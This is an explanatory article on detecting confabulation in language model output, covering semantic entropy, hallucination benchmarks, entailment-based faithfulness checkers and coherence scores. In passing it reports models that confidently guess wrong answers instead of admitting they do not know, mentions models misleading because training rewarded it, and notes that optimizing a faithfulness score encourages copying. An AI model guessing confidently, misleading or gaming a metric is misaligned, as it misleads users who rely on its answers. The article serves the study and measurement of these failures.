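# Measuring semantic coherence in language model outputs to detect confabulation

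## Confabulation and the kinds of coherence that can be measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write fluently on almost any subject, including those about which they learned little or learned wrong information in training. When a model lacks a fact, it often makes up a plausible one, and nothing in the wording shows that it is made up. Researchers have proposed many scores for detecting such statements without looking up the answer. Most measure whether a text agrees with itself, whether it agrees with the document it should draw on, or whether several answers from one model to the same question agree with each other.

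*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the kind of mistake these scores are meant to detect. Sotorasib is a lung cancer drug that blocks a mutated form of the protein KRAS. The mutation is called G12C because cysteine (C) replaces glycine (G) at position 12. When a user asks for the drug's target, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutation, even though the instructions are identical. Someone who asks only once gets one confident answer and no sign that the model could have given the other.

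### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could add next, given the question and the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

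Suppose that after "KRAS G12" a model gives C a probability of 0.6, D 0.3 and V (another mutation) 0.1. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is real. About four times in ten, the draw will produce a wrong letter, D or V. Which letter is drawn depends on the random seed, a number that sets the random draws and has nothing to do with pharmacology.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.1, C rises from 60% to about 99.9%. At 2, the probabilities of the three letters move closer together, to roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but kept only the most likely tokens, stopping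 once their combined probability reached 0.9. In the invented example, that would remove V and leave C and D at odds of two to one.

Lowering the temperature makes the answers more consistent but leaves the model no better informed. If the model had put 0.6 on D, the wrong answer, and 0.3 on C, it would answer D 99.9% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. The only visible sign of trouble, the variation between answers, would be gone. This is why Farquhar and colleagues drew their comparison answers at temperature 1. They used a separate answer at temperature 0.1 only as an estimate of the model's best attempt, to judge whether it was right.

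The draw also affects the text that follows. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so once "G12D" is in the text, the most likely continuation is a passage about G12D. One wrong letter drawn by chance can therefore lead to a coherent paragraph about the wrong mutation.

### Hallucination, and how often models guess

False model output is usually called hallucination. Farquhar and colleagues quote an older definition, "content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which suits tasks like summarizing, where the model is given a source. With chatbots, people now use the word for nearly every kind of error. This broad sense is useful as a cover term, so hallucination here means output that is false or that its source does not support, whatever the cause.

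Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to restrict the word "hallucination" to confident errors. They would exclude responses such as "I don't know" and "I am not sure, but maybe", because a reader who sees doubt expressed knows to check. They audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

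The difference between guessing and admitting ignorance is large in current models. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures it with factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This rate shows how often a model guesses when it should have admitted that it did not know.

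Leading models differ widely in how often they guess on questions they cannot answer correctly. On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates on the same version of the test of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

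Greater knowledge does not seem to stop models from guessing. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, ten points more than Argon, but also guessed more often on the rest. Claude Fable 5.2, the most knowledgeable model on the benchmark, got 79% right and had a net score (correct answers minus incorrect ones) of 67. That implies it answered about 12 of every 100 questions incorrectly. Since it failed to get about 21 right, its guessing rate was above one half. A model with high accuracy can still have a high hallucination rate, because the rate is calculated only over the questions it did not answer correctly. For the same reason, a high rate need not mean many wrong answers overall.

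*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported that the two most accurate models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, reached only 39% accuracy, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Comparing later rates with these needs some care, because Artificial Analysis changed the question set in October 2026. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the older set (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and 4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%. A limit that matters more for what follows is that a wrong answer counts the same in these figures whether the model would repeat it on every attempt or change it on the next.

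### What counts as a confabulation

Farquhar and colleagues use that last distinction to define a confabulation as a fluent claim, like G12D in the sotorasib case, that is both wrong and arbitrary. Arbitrary means that the claim depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford group behind the paper, describes testing for this by asking the same question again with a different seed. If the answer changes, the model was making something up "for 'no reason'".

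The definition deliberately excludes several kinds of failure. A model that learned a common misconception from its training data will repeat it. A model may also mislead because training rewarded it for doing so, or fail through systematically faulty reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues think that all of these can look like confabulation from outside but have different causes, and that grouping them under one word is unhelpful. They state that their method does not address systematically bad answers.

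Doctors used the term "confabulation" before AI researchers did, and they define it differently. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, cite a clinical definition on which "a patient generates a false memory without the intention of deceit". The patient fills a gap in memory and believes the result. This definition doesn't require the story to change when the doctor asks again. Some people prefer the term to "hallucination" because it doesn't suggest that a language model perceives things, it carries less stigma, and healthy people also confabulate when they reconstruct a memory. These reasons don't depend on whether a model's answer changes with the random seed.

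Kim and colleagues start from the clinical idea of missing knowledge and reach a definition of confabulation that reverses Farquhar's in one important case. They put a question to a model in many forms, using paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions, and different sampling settings. If the model's original answer was wrong but any variant produces the right one, the knowledge must have been accessible, and they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a psychology puzzle in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to say "two", although they know it was Noah's ark. If no variant produces the right answer, they call the error a confabulation when the model never expresses doubt, and put the response in a separate category of expressed uncertainty when it does.

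By this test, the G12D answer in the original example is a semantic illusion rather than a confabulation, because the model sometimes outputs G12C. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

The table works through some possible patterns, with G12C as the right answer throughout and a wrong answer at the first attempt.

| What the model answers | 2024 definition (Farquhar) | 2026 definition (Kim) | Do repeated answers to the original question disagree? |
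|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes D, sometimes C | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Yes |
| D, V or R, but never C in any wording | Confabulation | Confabulation | Yes |
| D every time, in any wording | Consistent error | Confabulation | No |
| D every time, but C after a rewording | Consistent error | Semantic illusion | No |

The clash matters because a score based on disagreement can detect an error only when the model's answers differ, as they do in the first two rows. In the third row, the model gives G12D ten times out of ten, so the score reports the lowest possible risk, and collecting more answers will not help. When one paper reports that consistency methods detect confabulations and another calls confabulations a blind spot, they are mostly describing different errors, so the second does not necessarily refute the first.

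These scores can still detect some of what the 2026 definition covers, because a model that knows nothing about sotorasib may well give answers that disagree, as in the second row. Experiments are needed to show how common each pattern is. Kim and colleagues found that existing methods detected what they label confabulations only slightly less often than semantic illusions, but the gap widened when the instructions invited the model to admit doubt. Their label also depends on how many paraphrases they try. Another paraphrase might always bring out a right answer, which would reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion, but no paraphrase can do the reverse, so their count of confabulations is an upper limit.

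Below, "confabulation" means an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, as in the 2024 definition. A wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample is called a self-consistent error.

### Four properties that share the name of coherence

"Coherence" is at least as slippery a word. Writers on language models use it for four properties that come apart easily, and a made-up example shows how. A user gives a model a leaflet, which reads: "The Alder Bridge opened in 1931, after two years of work." The user asks when the bridge opened and who designed it. The model answers:

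> The Alder Bridge opened in 1931, after two years of construction. Edith Marlowe, an engineer at the county office, designed it, so local people still call it Marlowe's Bridge.

This answer has discourse coherence, meaning that its sentences connect and follow one another well. The second sentence follows from the first, "its" refers back to the bridge, and the nickname is explained. The answer also has internal consistency, since no statement in it contradicts another. These two properties are easy to confuse. If the model had added "Work began in the autumn of 1930", the text would flow just as smoothly, but it would contradict itself, because two years of construction could not fit between that date and an opening in 1931.

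The answer does badly on faithfulness, which requires that the source support everything in the text. The leaflet supports the date but doesn't mention Marlowe, the county office or the nickname. Suppose the user asks the question four more times, and the model names the designer as Marlowe, Thomas Reeve, Marlowe again and Henry Cole, but always gives the year as 1931. The fourth property, cross-sample consistency, is how far a model's answers to the same question agree in meaning. Here it is high for the year and low for the designer, a difference that a single score for the whole answer would hide.

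None of the four is the same as truth. If the leaflet has the date wrong and the bridge opened in 1932, then "1931" is faithful to the source, consistent across samples, and false. If the county archive shows that Edith Marlowe did design the bridge, then the model's claim about her is correct but still unfaithful to the leaflet. A consistency score would also still mark that claim as doubtful, because disagreement between answers is evidence of guessing, even when a guess is correct.

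Checking these properties also requires different inputs. Discourse coherence and internal consistency can be checked from the text alone, so they are easy to check, but they are probably the weakest evidence about facts. A model builds each sentence on the ones before it, so after inventing a designer it will readily invent an employer and a nickname that fit. Sui and colleagues argue that confabulation is fundamentally a tendency towards storytelling, which makes text more coherent. In three collections of dialogue, they found that hallucinated replies scored higher than truthful ones on a measure of how story-like a text is, and that more story-like replies tended to score higher for coherence.

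That evidence is weaker than it looks. The gap was clear in one collection, FaithDial (0.62 against 0.52 on average), but people, not models, wrote the replies in it. In the collection of ChatGPT's output, the averages were 0.655 and 0.638. The link between storytelling and coherence was statistically significant but explained almost none of the variation. Still, nothing in these results suggests that invented text can be identified by how badly it reads.

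Checking faithfulness requires a source, and many questions come without one. Cross-sample consistency needs no source, but it does require access to the model and the money to run it several times. It is the only one of the four kinds of coherence that bears directly on arbitrariness, and therefore on confabulation in the 2024 sense.

### Entropy and AUROC

To turn "the answers disagree" into a number, researchers often use entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

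*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take ten answers to the sotorasib question, and use the share of each answer as its probability. If all ten are G12C, the entropy is 0. Nine of one and one of another give about 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69. Six G12C, three G12D and one G12V give 0.90. Ten different answers would give 2.30, the most that ten answers can reach.

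Ten answers of G12D also give 0. The formula contains the shares of the answers and nothing about which of them is right.

A second difficulty is determining which answers count as the same. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Compared as strings of characters, these are three different answers with an entropy of 1.10, even though the model gave the same answer each time. To correct for this, they use semantic entropy, which is computed after grouping answers by meaning.

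A risk score like this is useful only if wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A detector that ranks at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

Suppose a model answers five questions and entropy is the risk score. Its two wrong answers have entropies of 0.90 and 0.33, and its three right answers have entropies of 0, 0 and 0.69. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in every pair except 0.33 against 0.69, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

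If we add a sixth question, on which the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy for that question is 0. This ties with two of the right answers, which earns half a point each, and is lower than the third, which earns nothing. The total is now six out of nine, or 0.67. The detector has not changed and handles the arbitrary errors as well as before, but the one self-consistent error lowers its score by 0.16.

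Published figures contain this effect. Farquhar and colleagues test whether their score predicts wrong answers of every kind, because their datasets record which answers are wrong but not why. They therefore describe their results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. That reasoning is fair for research on confabulation, but a doctor about to act on an answer about sotorasib wants to know whether it is wrong for any reason, and the lower, reported figure is the relevant one for that purpose.

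## Checking an answer against its source with entailment models

Checking an answer against a source document can catch an error even when the model repeats it every time. If a model answers that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, comparing that single answer with the drug's label, which names G12C, reveals the mistake. However, someone has to supply the label, and the check can be no more reliable than the document.

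These checks measure faithfulness. Most test for entailment, which means that one statement, if true, makes another true.

### What an NLI model computes

A natural language inference (NLI) model is a classifier that takes two texts, a premise assumed to be true and a hypothesis to test against it. It outputs probabilities, which add up to one, for three labels: entailment (the premise makes the hypothesis true), contradiction (the premise makes it false) and neutral (the premise does neither).

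Suppose the premise is a sentence from the Alder Bridge leaflet, "The Alder Bridge opened in 1931, after two years of work." For the hypothesis "The bridge opened before 1940", a good classifier puts nearly all of the probability on entailment. For "The bridge opened in 1940", most of it should go to contradiction, and for "Edith Marlowe designed the bridge", to neutral. The order of the texts matters, since a bridge that opened before 1940 need not have opened in 1931. A faithfulness check usually treats the source as the premise and the claims in the answer as the hypotheses, as Cherif (2026) describes in *HalluScan*, a comparison of detection methods. Semantic entropy uses the same classifiers to decide which sampled answers mean the same thing.

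The classifier is usually a small language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that reads both texts as one sequence and produces a raw score for each label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three. Raw scores of 4 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction become about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

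Training requires many pairs that people have labeled. For each pair, the training program computes a loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, and then adjusts the classifier slightly to lower the loss. In the example above, the loss is 0.07 if entailment is the correct label and 4.1 if contradiction is, so confident mistakes cause the largest corrections. The labeled pairs come from public collections. SNLI consists of statements about image captions, MNLI covers many kinds of writing, and ANLI contains examples that people wrote to fool existing classifiers. VitaminC pairs claims with nearly identical pieces of evidence, one that supports the claim and one that does not.

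A general language model can do the same job from instructions alone. The prompt contains the source, the claim and a request to decide whether the source supports the claim, and a program then extracts the verdict from the reply. The model usually answers yes or no instead of giving three probabilities. Developers can also ask it to reason before it answers, or to check a list of claims at once.

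### From pairs of sentences to one score

NLI datasets mostly contain single sentences, while a source may run to many pages and an answer to several paragraphs. The usual solution is to split both texts into pieces, compare every piece of the answer with every piece of the source, and combine the results.

Suppose that the bridge leaflet has three sentences:

1. The Alder Bridge opened in 1931, after two years of work.
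2. The county's engineers supervised the building.
3. A flood closed the bridge for a month in 1952.

A model's summary has two sentences: "The Alder Bridge opened in 1931. Edith Marlowe, a county engineer, designed it." An NLI model compares each of them with each of the three source sentences, and the six entailment probabilities form a matrix. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Summary sentence | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Best |
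|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1931 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Marlowe designed it | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The next step keeps only the best source sentence for each claim, because one sentence that supports a claim is enough and the rest of the source need not mention it. This gives 0.95 and 0.30. Their mean is 0.625 and their minimum is 0.30. If *e*ᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence *j* entails claim *i*, the two scores for an answer with *n* claims are

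mean score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *e*ᵢⱼ

minimum score = minᵢ maxⱼ *e*ᵢⱼ

The mean score hides a single unsupported claim in a long answer. Adding eight sentences that each score 0.95 against the leaflet raises the mean from 0.625 to 0.885, although the answer still contains the invented designer. A writer could therefore raise the score by padding the answer with supported sentences.

The minimum stays at 0.30 however much padding surrounds the claim about Marlowe, but it also stays at 0.30 if all ten sentences are invented, so it doesn't show how much of the answer is wrong. A single classifier mistake can also lower it. If the classifier gives a low score to one in twenty supported sentences, and these mistakes are independent, a fully supported answer of twenty sentences has a 64% chance of getting a low minimum.

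Keeping only the best source sentence loses information too. If one sentence of the leaflet supports a date and a later one corrects it, the correction does not affect the score. Because the matrix holds only entailment probabilities, a claim the source contradicts looks the same as one it never mentions. For most purposes, showing the reader the row of best values, here 0.95 and 0.30, is better than showing either summary of it.

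### SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, made this matrix method work for news summaries. Earlier researchers had given NLI models whole articles and whole summaries, and got results barely better than guessing. In one example of this failure, a four-sentence article did not support the last sentence of its three-sentence summary, yet the NLI model assigned an entailment probability of 0.91 when given both texts whole. When the texts were compared sentence by sentence, the highest entailment probabilities for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.67.

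To test the method, Laban and colleagues combined six collections of summaries that people had labeled as consistent or inconsistent with the source article. The share of consistent summaries ranged from under 7% in one collection to over 90% in another. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a program that approves everything is right 90% of the time when 90% of the summaries are consistent. They instead used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of consistent summaries that the checker accepts and the share of inconsistent ones that it rejects, so a program that approves everything scores 50%.

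The basic version, which averages the best match for each summary sentence, reached 72.1%. A second version reached 74.4% by replacing the best match with the output of a small trained layer. For each summary sentence, this layer converts a 50-bin histogram of the entailment probabilities against all the source sentences into one value, so that a single chance match counts for less. The best earlier method, which generated questions and compared the answers found in the two texts, had reached 69.4%.

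The benefit of splitting also depended on the classifier's training data. With a classifier trained on MNLI alone, splitting both texts into sentences raised the basic version's score from 56.4% to 70.3%. With one trained on MNLI and VitaminC, the basic version scored 72.1% whether both texts were split or left whole, and its best score, 73.1%, came from splitting the summary but leaving the article whole. Splitting the source therefore seems to have partly compensated for poor training data, while splitting the answer kept some value of its own.

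AlignScore, which Yuheng Zha and colleagues published in 2023, relies on more and broader training. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes it as a RoBERTa model trained on data from seven language tasks, including NLI, question answering and paraphrase. It splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the answer into sentences, takes each sentence's score from the chunk that best supports it, and averages the scores. A chunk can contain several sentences that support a claim only in combination.

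Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) argued in *MiniCheck* that the existing training data was too easy. In one of their examples, a radio guest replies to the airlines' excuses with "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines". A model summarized this as experts disagreeing that weather and labor problems are beyond the airlines' control. The summary is right about labor but wrong about weather, which the guest accepts as an excuse. To find the error, a checker must identify the several claims in one sentence and combine remarks by two speakers.

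GPT-4 generated hard cases through two procedures. The first splits a claim into atomic facts (single pieces of information). For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together, then writes a document containing all these sentences. Removing one sentence from a pair produces a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim. In the second procedure, GPT-4 summarizes each part of a real document, and sentences are then removed one at a time to find which ones the summary depends on. The labels "contradiction" and "neutral" are merged into one, "unsupported".

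The comparison below uses LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues assembled from ten collections, most of which contain text by recent language models. The cost is for checking all of the roughly 13,000 test claims.

| Checker | Training examples | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, basic version | 371,000 | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 4,700,000 | 70.4% | $0.20 |
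| MiniCheck, largest version | 35,000 | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | none for this task | 75.3% | $107 |

MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 at less than 1/400 of the cost, and it was trained on less than 1% as many examples as AlignScore. An NLI model with 11 billion parameters, over ten times as many as MiniCheck, scored 61.0%. The content of the training data evidently mattered more than the size of the classifier or the number of examples.

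It is not settled whether sentences should be split further into atomic facts. Splitting is popular because a sentence can be half right, but it requires many more comparisons. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic facts, so checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. Tang and colleagues found that splitting changed GPT-4's result by 0.3 points and AlignScore's by 1.1, lowered their own best model's by 1.4, and required two to four times as much computation.

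In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that splitting summaries into claims raised the larger AlignScore model from 58.3% to 65.2% and a MiniCheck model from 62.5% to 68.8%. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents for a model to answer from.) This is compatible with the result from Tang and colleagues, who compared facts with sentences rather than with whole summaries. Together the results suggest that small classifiers gain from checking single sentences instead of whole summaries, but gain little from splitting the sentences further. A newer MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters did better on whole summaries than on claims, at 73.5% against 71.2%.

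### Grounding benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Fluent modern models make subtler mistakes than the summarizers of 2020, and checkers have had difficulty detecting them. FaithBench tests checkers on these mistakes with 75 articles, each summarized by ten language models. The articles are those on which existing detectors disagreed most. Human annotators marked each unsupported passage as unwanted, benign (absent from the article but backed by general knowledge) or questionable.

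Tamber and colleagues ran a range of checkers on FaithBench and three other collections. The best average balanced accuracy was 77.4%, from GPT-4o with a prompt that asks for reasoning before the verdict. On FaithBench itself, the highest score was 68.8%, from OpenAI's o3-mini. FaithBench is designed to be hard, so this figure is a poor guide to performance on ordinary summaries. The wording of the prompt also made a large difference to small models. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 67.8% when it checked a list of claims, but about 58% with either of two prompts that had it judge the summary as a whole.

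The paper's own remedy, FaithJudge, shows the judge nine other summaries of the same article, with their human annotations, before it rates a new one. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench to 84.0%. It caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted content and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent ones. The method needs people to annotate several summaries of the same article first, which is feasible for a benchmark that reuses its articles but not for a user with a new document.

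Vectara, where several of these researchers work, has ranked models by faithfulness since 2023 using its HHEM classifier. In late 2025 it replaced the test with a harder one. Each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, medicine and finance, with instructions to use only the passage and not to infer. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score under 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara reports refusals separately, as an answer rate, because a model could improve its ranking by refusing difficult articles.

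Hallucination rates do not follow general ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had a rate of 3.3%, while the far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. One possible reason is that stronger models draw more conclusions from the source text, which the instructions forbid. By May 2026, according to CodingFleet (2026), a coding-tool vendor that reproduces the leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro was at 10.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 10.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0%.

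Rates this low are hard to measure with an imperfect classifier. Suppose 5% of a model's summaries contain something unsupported, and the classifier catches 70% of these but also flags 10% of the good ones. The leaderboard would show a rate of 13%, and most of the flagged summaries would be false alarms. A classifier that rarely flags anything would make the rate look too low. If a table on the benchmark site Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* (2026) is right, a Vectara detector made no false alarms on that collection but found only 27% of the bad answers. Tamber and colleagues also compared rankings of ten models with the ranking from human annotations. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, the older HHEM leaderboard reversed 16 and FaithJudge reversed six.

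Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses prompted language models as judges. Each prompt combines a request with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and the model being tested must write a long answer using only that document. Of the 1,719 prompts, 859 remain private so that developers cannot train on them. One unsupported claim makes the whole answer count as inaccurate, which resembles scoring an answer by its least supported claim. Judges also reject answers that don't properly address the request. In one example, a user asks for the pros and cons of wind power and gets little more than "Wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean". This answer is useless to the user, even though the document supports all of it.

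Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first version of the FACTS Grounding benchmark with 83.6%, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), and LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page later listed Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%. In December 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version, which kept the same prompts but replaced the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 69.9% on this version, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

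A drop of 15 points on the same questions is probably due more to the judges than to the model. Cheng and colleagues tested judges on 320 answers that people had also rated, and their precision and recall figures imply the following counts.

| Judge | Unsupported answers caught (of 68) | Supported answers wrongly flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 10 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 19 | 54 |
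| GPT-4o (first version) | 20 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (second version) | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 (second version) | 46 | 69 |

The older judges approved most unsupported answers, which helps explain the high early scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 81% of answers, more than any other judge tested, by approving nearly everything. The newer judges catch far more unsupported answers, but people disagreed with GPT-5 on 69 of the 115 answers it flagged. Misses and false alarms partly cancel when averaged over many answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, approved 77% of the answers, close to the 79% that people approved. A benchmark can therefore give a reasonably accurate overall score even if its judge is unreliable on individual answers.

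### Where entailment checks go wrong

Several of the failures follow directly from the matrix. Suppose a source states in one place that work on a bridge began in 1929 and in another that it took two years. The claim that the bridge was finished in 1931 follows from the two sentences together but from neither alone, so every entry in its row is low, and combining the entries can't produce a high score. Laban and colleagues tried comparing claims with pairs of neighboring source sentences, which improved the basic version by less than a point. AlignScore's chunks and MiniCheck's training handle the problem better, as long as the evidence is close together. None of the collections in LLM-AggreFact requires a checker to combine passages from distant parts of a document or from different documents, so its scores don't measure that ability.

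Checking the bridge claim also requires adding two to 1929. Classifiers learn from patterns in labeled text, which prepares them poorly for arithmetic, unit conversion, or deciding whether "nearly 400" fairly describes 397. High scores on the large benchmarks are little evidence that a classifier can do these things, because the people who wrote the prompts for FACTS Grounding were told to avoid mathematical and logical reasoning.

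Numbers and negations are also difficult because a tiny change in wording can reverse the meaning. This is the main reason to use entailment rather than a simpler measure of text similarity. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) took 1,001 answers from a science forum on Reddit and corrupted each one, either by negating a statement or by swapping a term, such as RNA for DNA. A common similarity measure still scored corrupted statements above 0.85 when they inverted the facts. An NLI model at least has a label for contradiction, and it can be trained on collections such as VitaminC, which contain pairs of similarly worded sentences. When Laban and colleagues added VitaminC to the training data of their large classifier, the basic version gained 1.2 points and the trained version gained 1.4.

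Prompted judges also have this problem. GPT-4o correctly classified 67% of the answers in ReFACT and located the swapped term in 47% of cases. Across models, about 61% of the wrongly highlighted passages were unrelated to the actual error. These tests supplied no source, so they measure a model's own knowledge as much as its reading. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that the passage a judge highlights explains its verdict.

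Splitting an answer into sentences also strips them of context. Someone who reads only "It opened two years later" can't tell what opened or when. A language model can rewrite each sentence to stand alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the Alder Bridge". Tang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, which rewrote between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the collection. The rewriting improved none of the checkers and made several slightly worse. Tang and colleagues suspect that classifiers infer the missing context fairly well when the source and claim share a topic, but they still expect rewriting to matter for finding the right documents.

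Long documents are hard to check whether or not they are divided. Laban and colleagues found that NLI models failed on undivided documents of 50 sentences or more. Dividing the document avoids this but creates more chances for an accidental match. If a classifier wrongly reports entailment for one unrelated pair in a hundred, and these errors are independent, there is about a 95% chance that it will report entailment at least once when comparing an invented claim with 300 source sentences. Vectara reports higher hallucination rates for longer articles. Language models may well make more mistakes on longer articles, but an automatic score cannot distinguish this from the classifier making more mistakes.

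A checker can also mistake a paraphrase for new information. If the leaflet has "a flood closed the bridge for a month" and the summary has "high water kept traffic off it for weeks", a classifier that misses the equivalence labels the second statement neutral, so it is counted as an invention. It is hard to tell how often this happens. The basic version of SummaC had its lowest score, 58.4%, on a collection whose summaries reword the article heavily. But on LLM-AggreFact, AlignScore did much better on summaries of that type (71.4%) than on summaries that stay closer to the article (52.4%), so rewording alone cannot explain the low scores.

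A model that copies sentences from the source gets a nearly perfect faithfulness score, as Tamber and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who trains a model to raise this score should therefore expect more copying. Vectara limits summaries to 20% of the article's length, but this only partly restrains copying.

### False sources and true additions

Even a perfect entailment model would misjudge some facts, because its only inputs are the source and the claim. If a leaflet gives the wrong opening date for a bridge, the model will score an answer that repeats the date as fully supported and penalize one that corrects it without comment for contradicting the source. That is the right result for someone who wants to know what the leaflet contains, but not for someone who wants to know when the bridge opened.

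True statements that the source doesn't contain fail for the same reason. Laban and colleagues call a summary with such an addition "accurate but inconsistent" and count it as an error, because most of what summarizers added at the time was false. That was reasonable in 2021, but it depended on the models of the time, and the justification weakens as models come to know more. In FaithBench, 84 summaries had benign additions as their worst fault, compared with 396 that had unwanted content. FaithJudge flagged only 34 of those 84, which suggests that a judge with broad knowledge of its own does not keep strictly to the source.

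Checking against more documents helps when an answer adds a true fact, because one of the documents may contain it. But it also increases the risk that a false source will support a wrong answer. Under the rule that Tang and colleagues use, a claim counts as supported if any one of the documents supports it. If a search returns five pages and one of them has the wrong year, that page alone is enough for an answer with the same wrong year to pass.

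## Scoring a single text for flow and self-contradiction

When no source is available, a program can still check an answer for discourse coherence (how well it flows) and internal consistency. A contradiction proves that something in the text is false, but flow is hardly evidence about the facts either way.

### Similarity between neighboring sentences

One common measure of flow comes from latent semantic analysis (LSA), a method designed to find documents that match a query in meaning, even if they share no words with it. As Foltz (1996) describes in *Latent semantic analysis for text-based research*, a program counts how often each word occurs in each document of a collection and puts the counts in a table with one row per word and one column per document. A matrix technique called singular value decomposition then approximates this table with far fewer dimensions, typically 100 to 300.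 Each word and each document gets a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per dimension.

Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. In Foltz's example, one document reports that the U.S.S. Nashville arrived in Colon harbor, and another mentions a warship in Colon harbor. The vectors for "warship" and "Nashville" are close together, even though the two words never occur in the same document.

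The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Foltz, Kintsch and Landauer (1998), in *The measurement of textual coherence with latent semantic analysis*, applied this to adjoining segments of a text. If the *n* sentences of a text have vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the score is

coherence = (1/(*n* − 1)) Σᵢ cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ₊₁)

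where *i* runs from 1 to *n* − 1. A text of three sentences with cosines of 0.7 and 0.5 between neighbors scores 0.6. The formula has survived LSA. Developers now usually take the vectors, called embeddings, from a neural network known as a sentence encoder.

Foltz compared the LSA score with how well readers understood four texts. The score accounted for 85% of the variation in comprehension, while a count of shared words accounted for 2%. With only four texts, a straight line can fit the data well by chance. Comprehension also doesn't show that a text is true, since readers can perfectly understand a false account.

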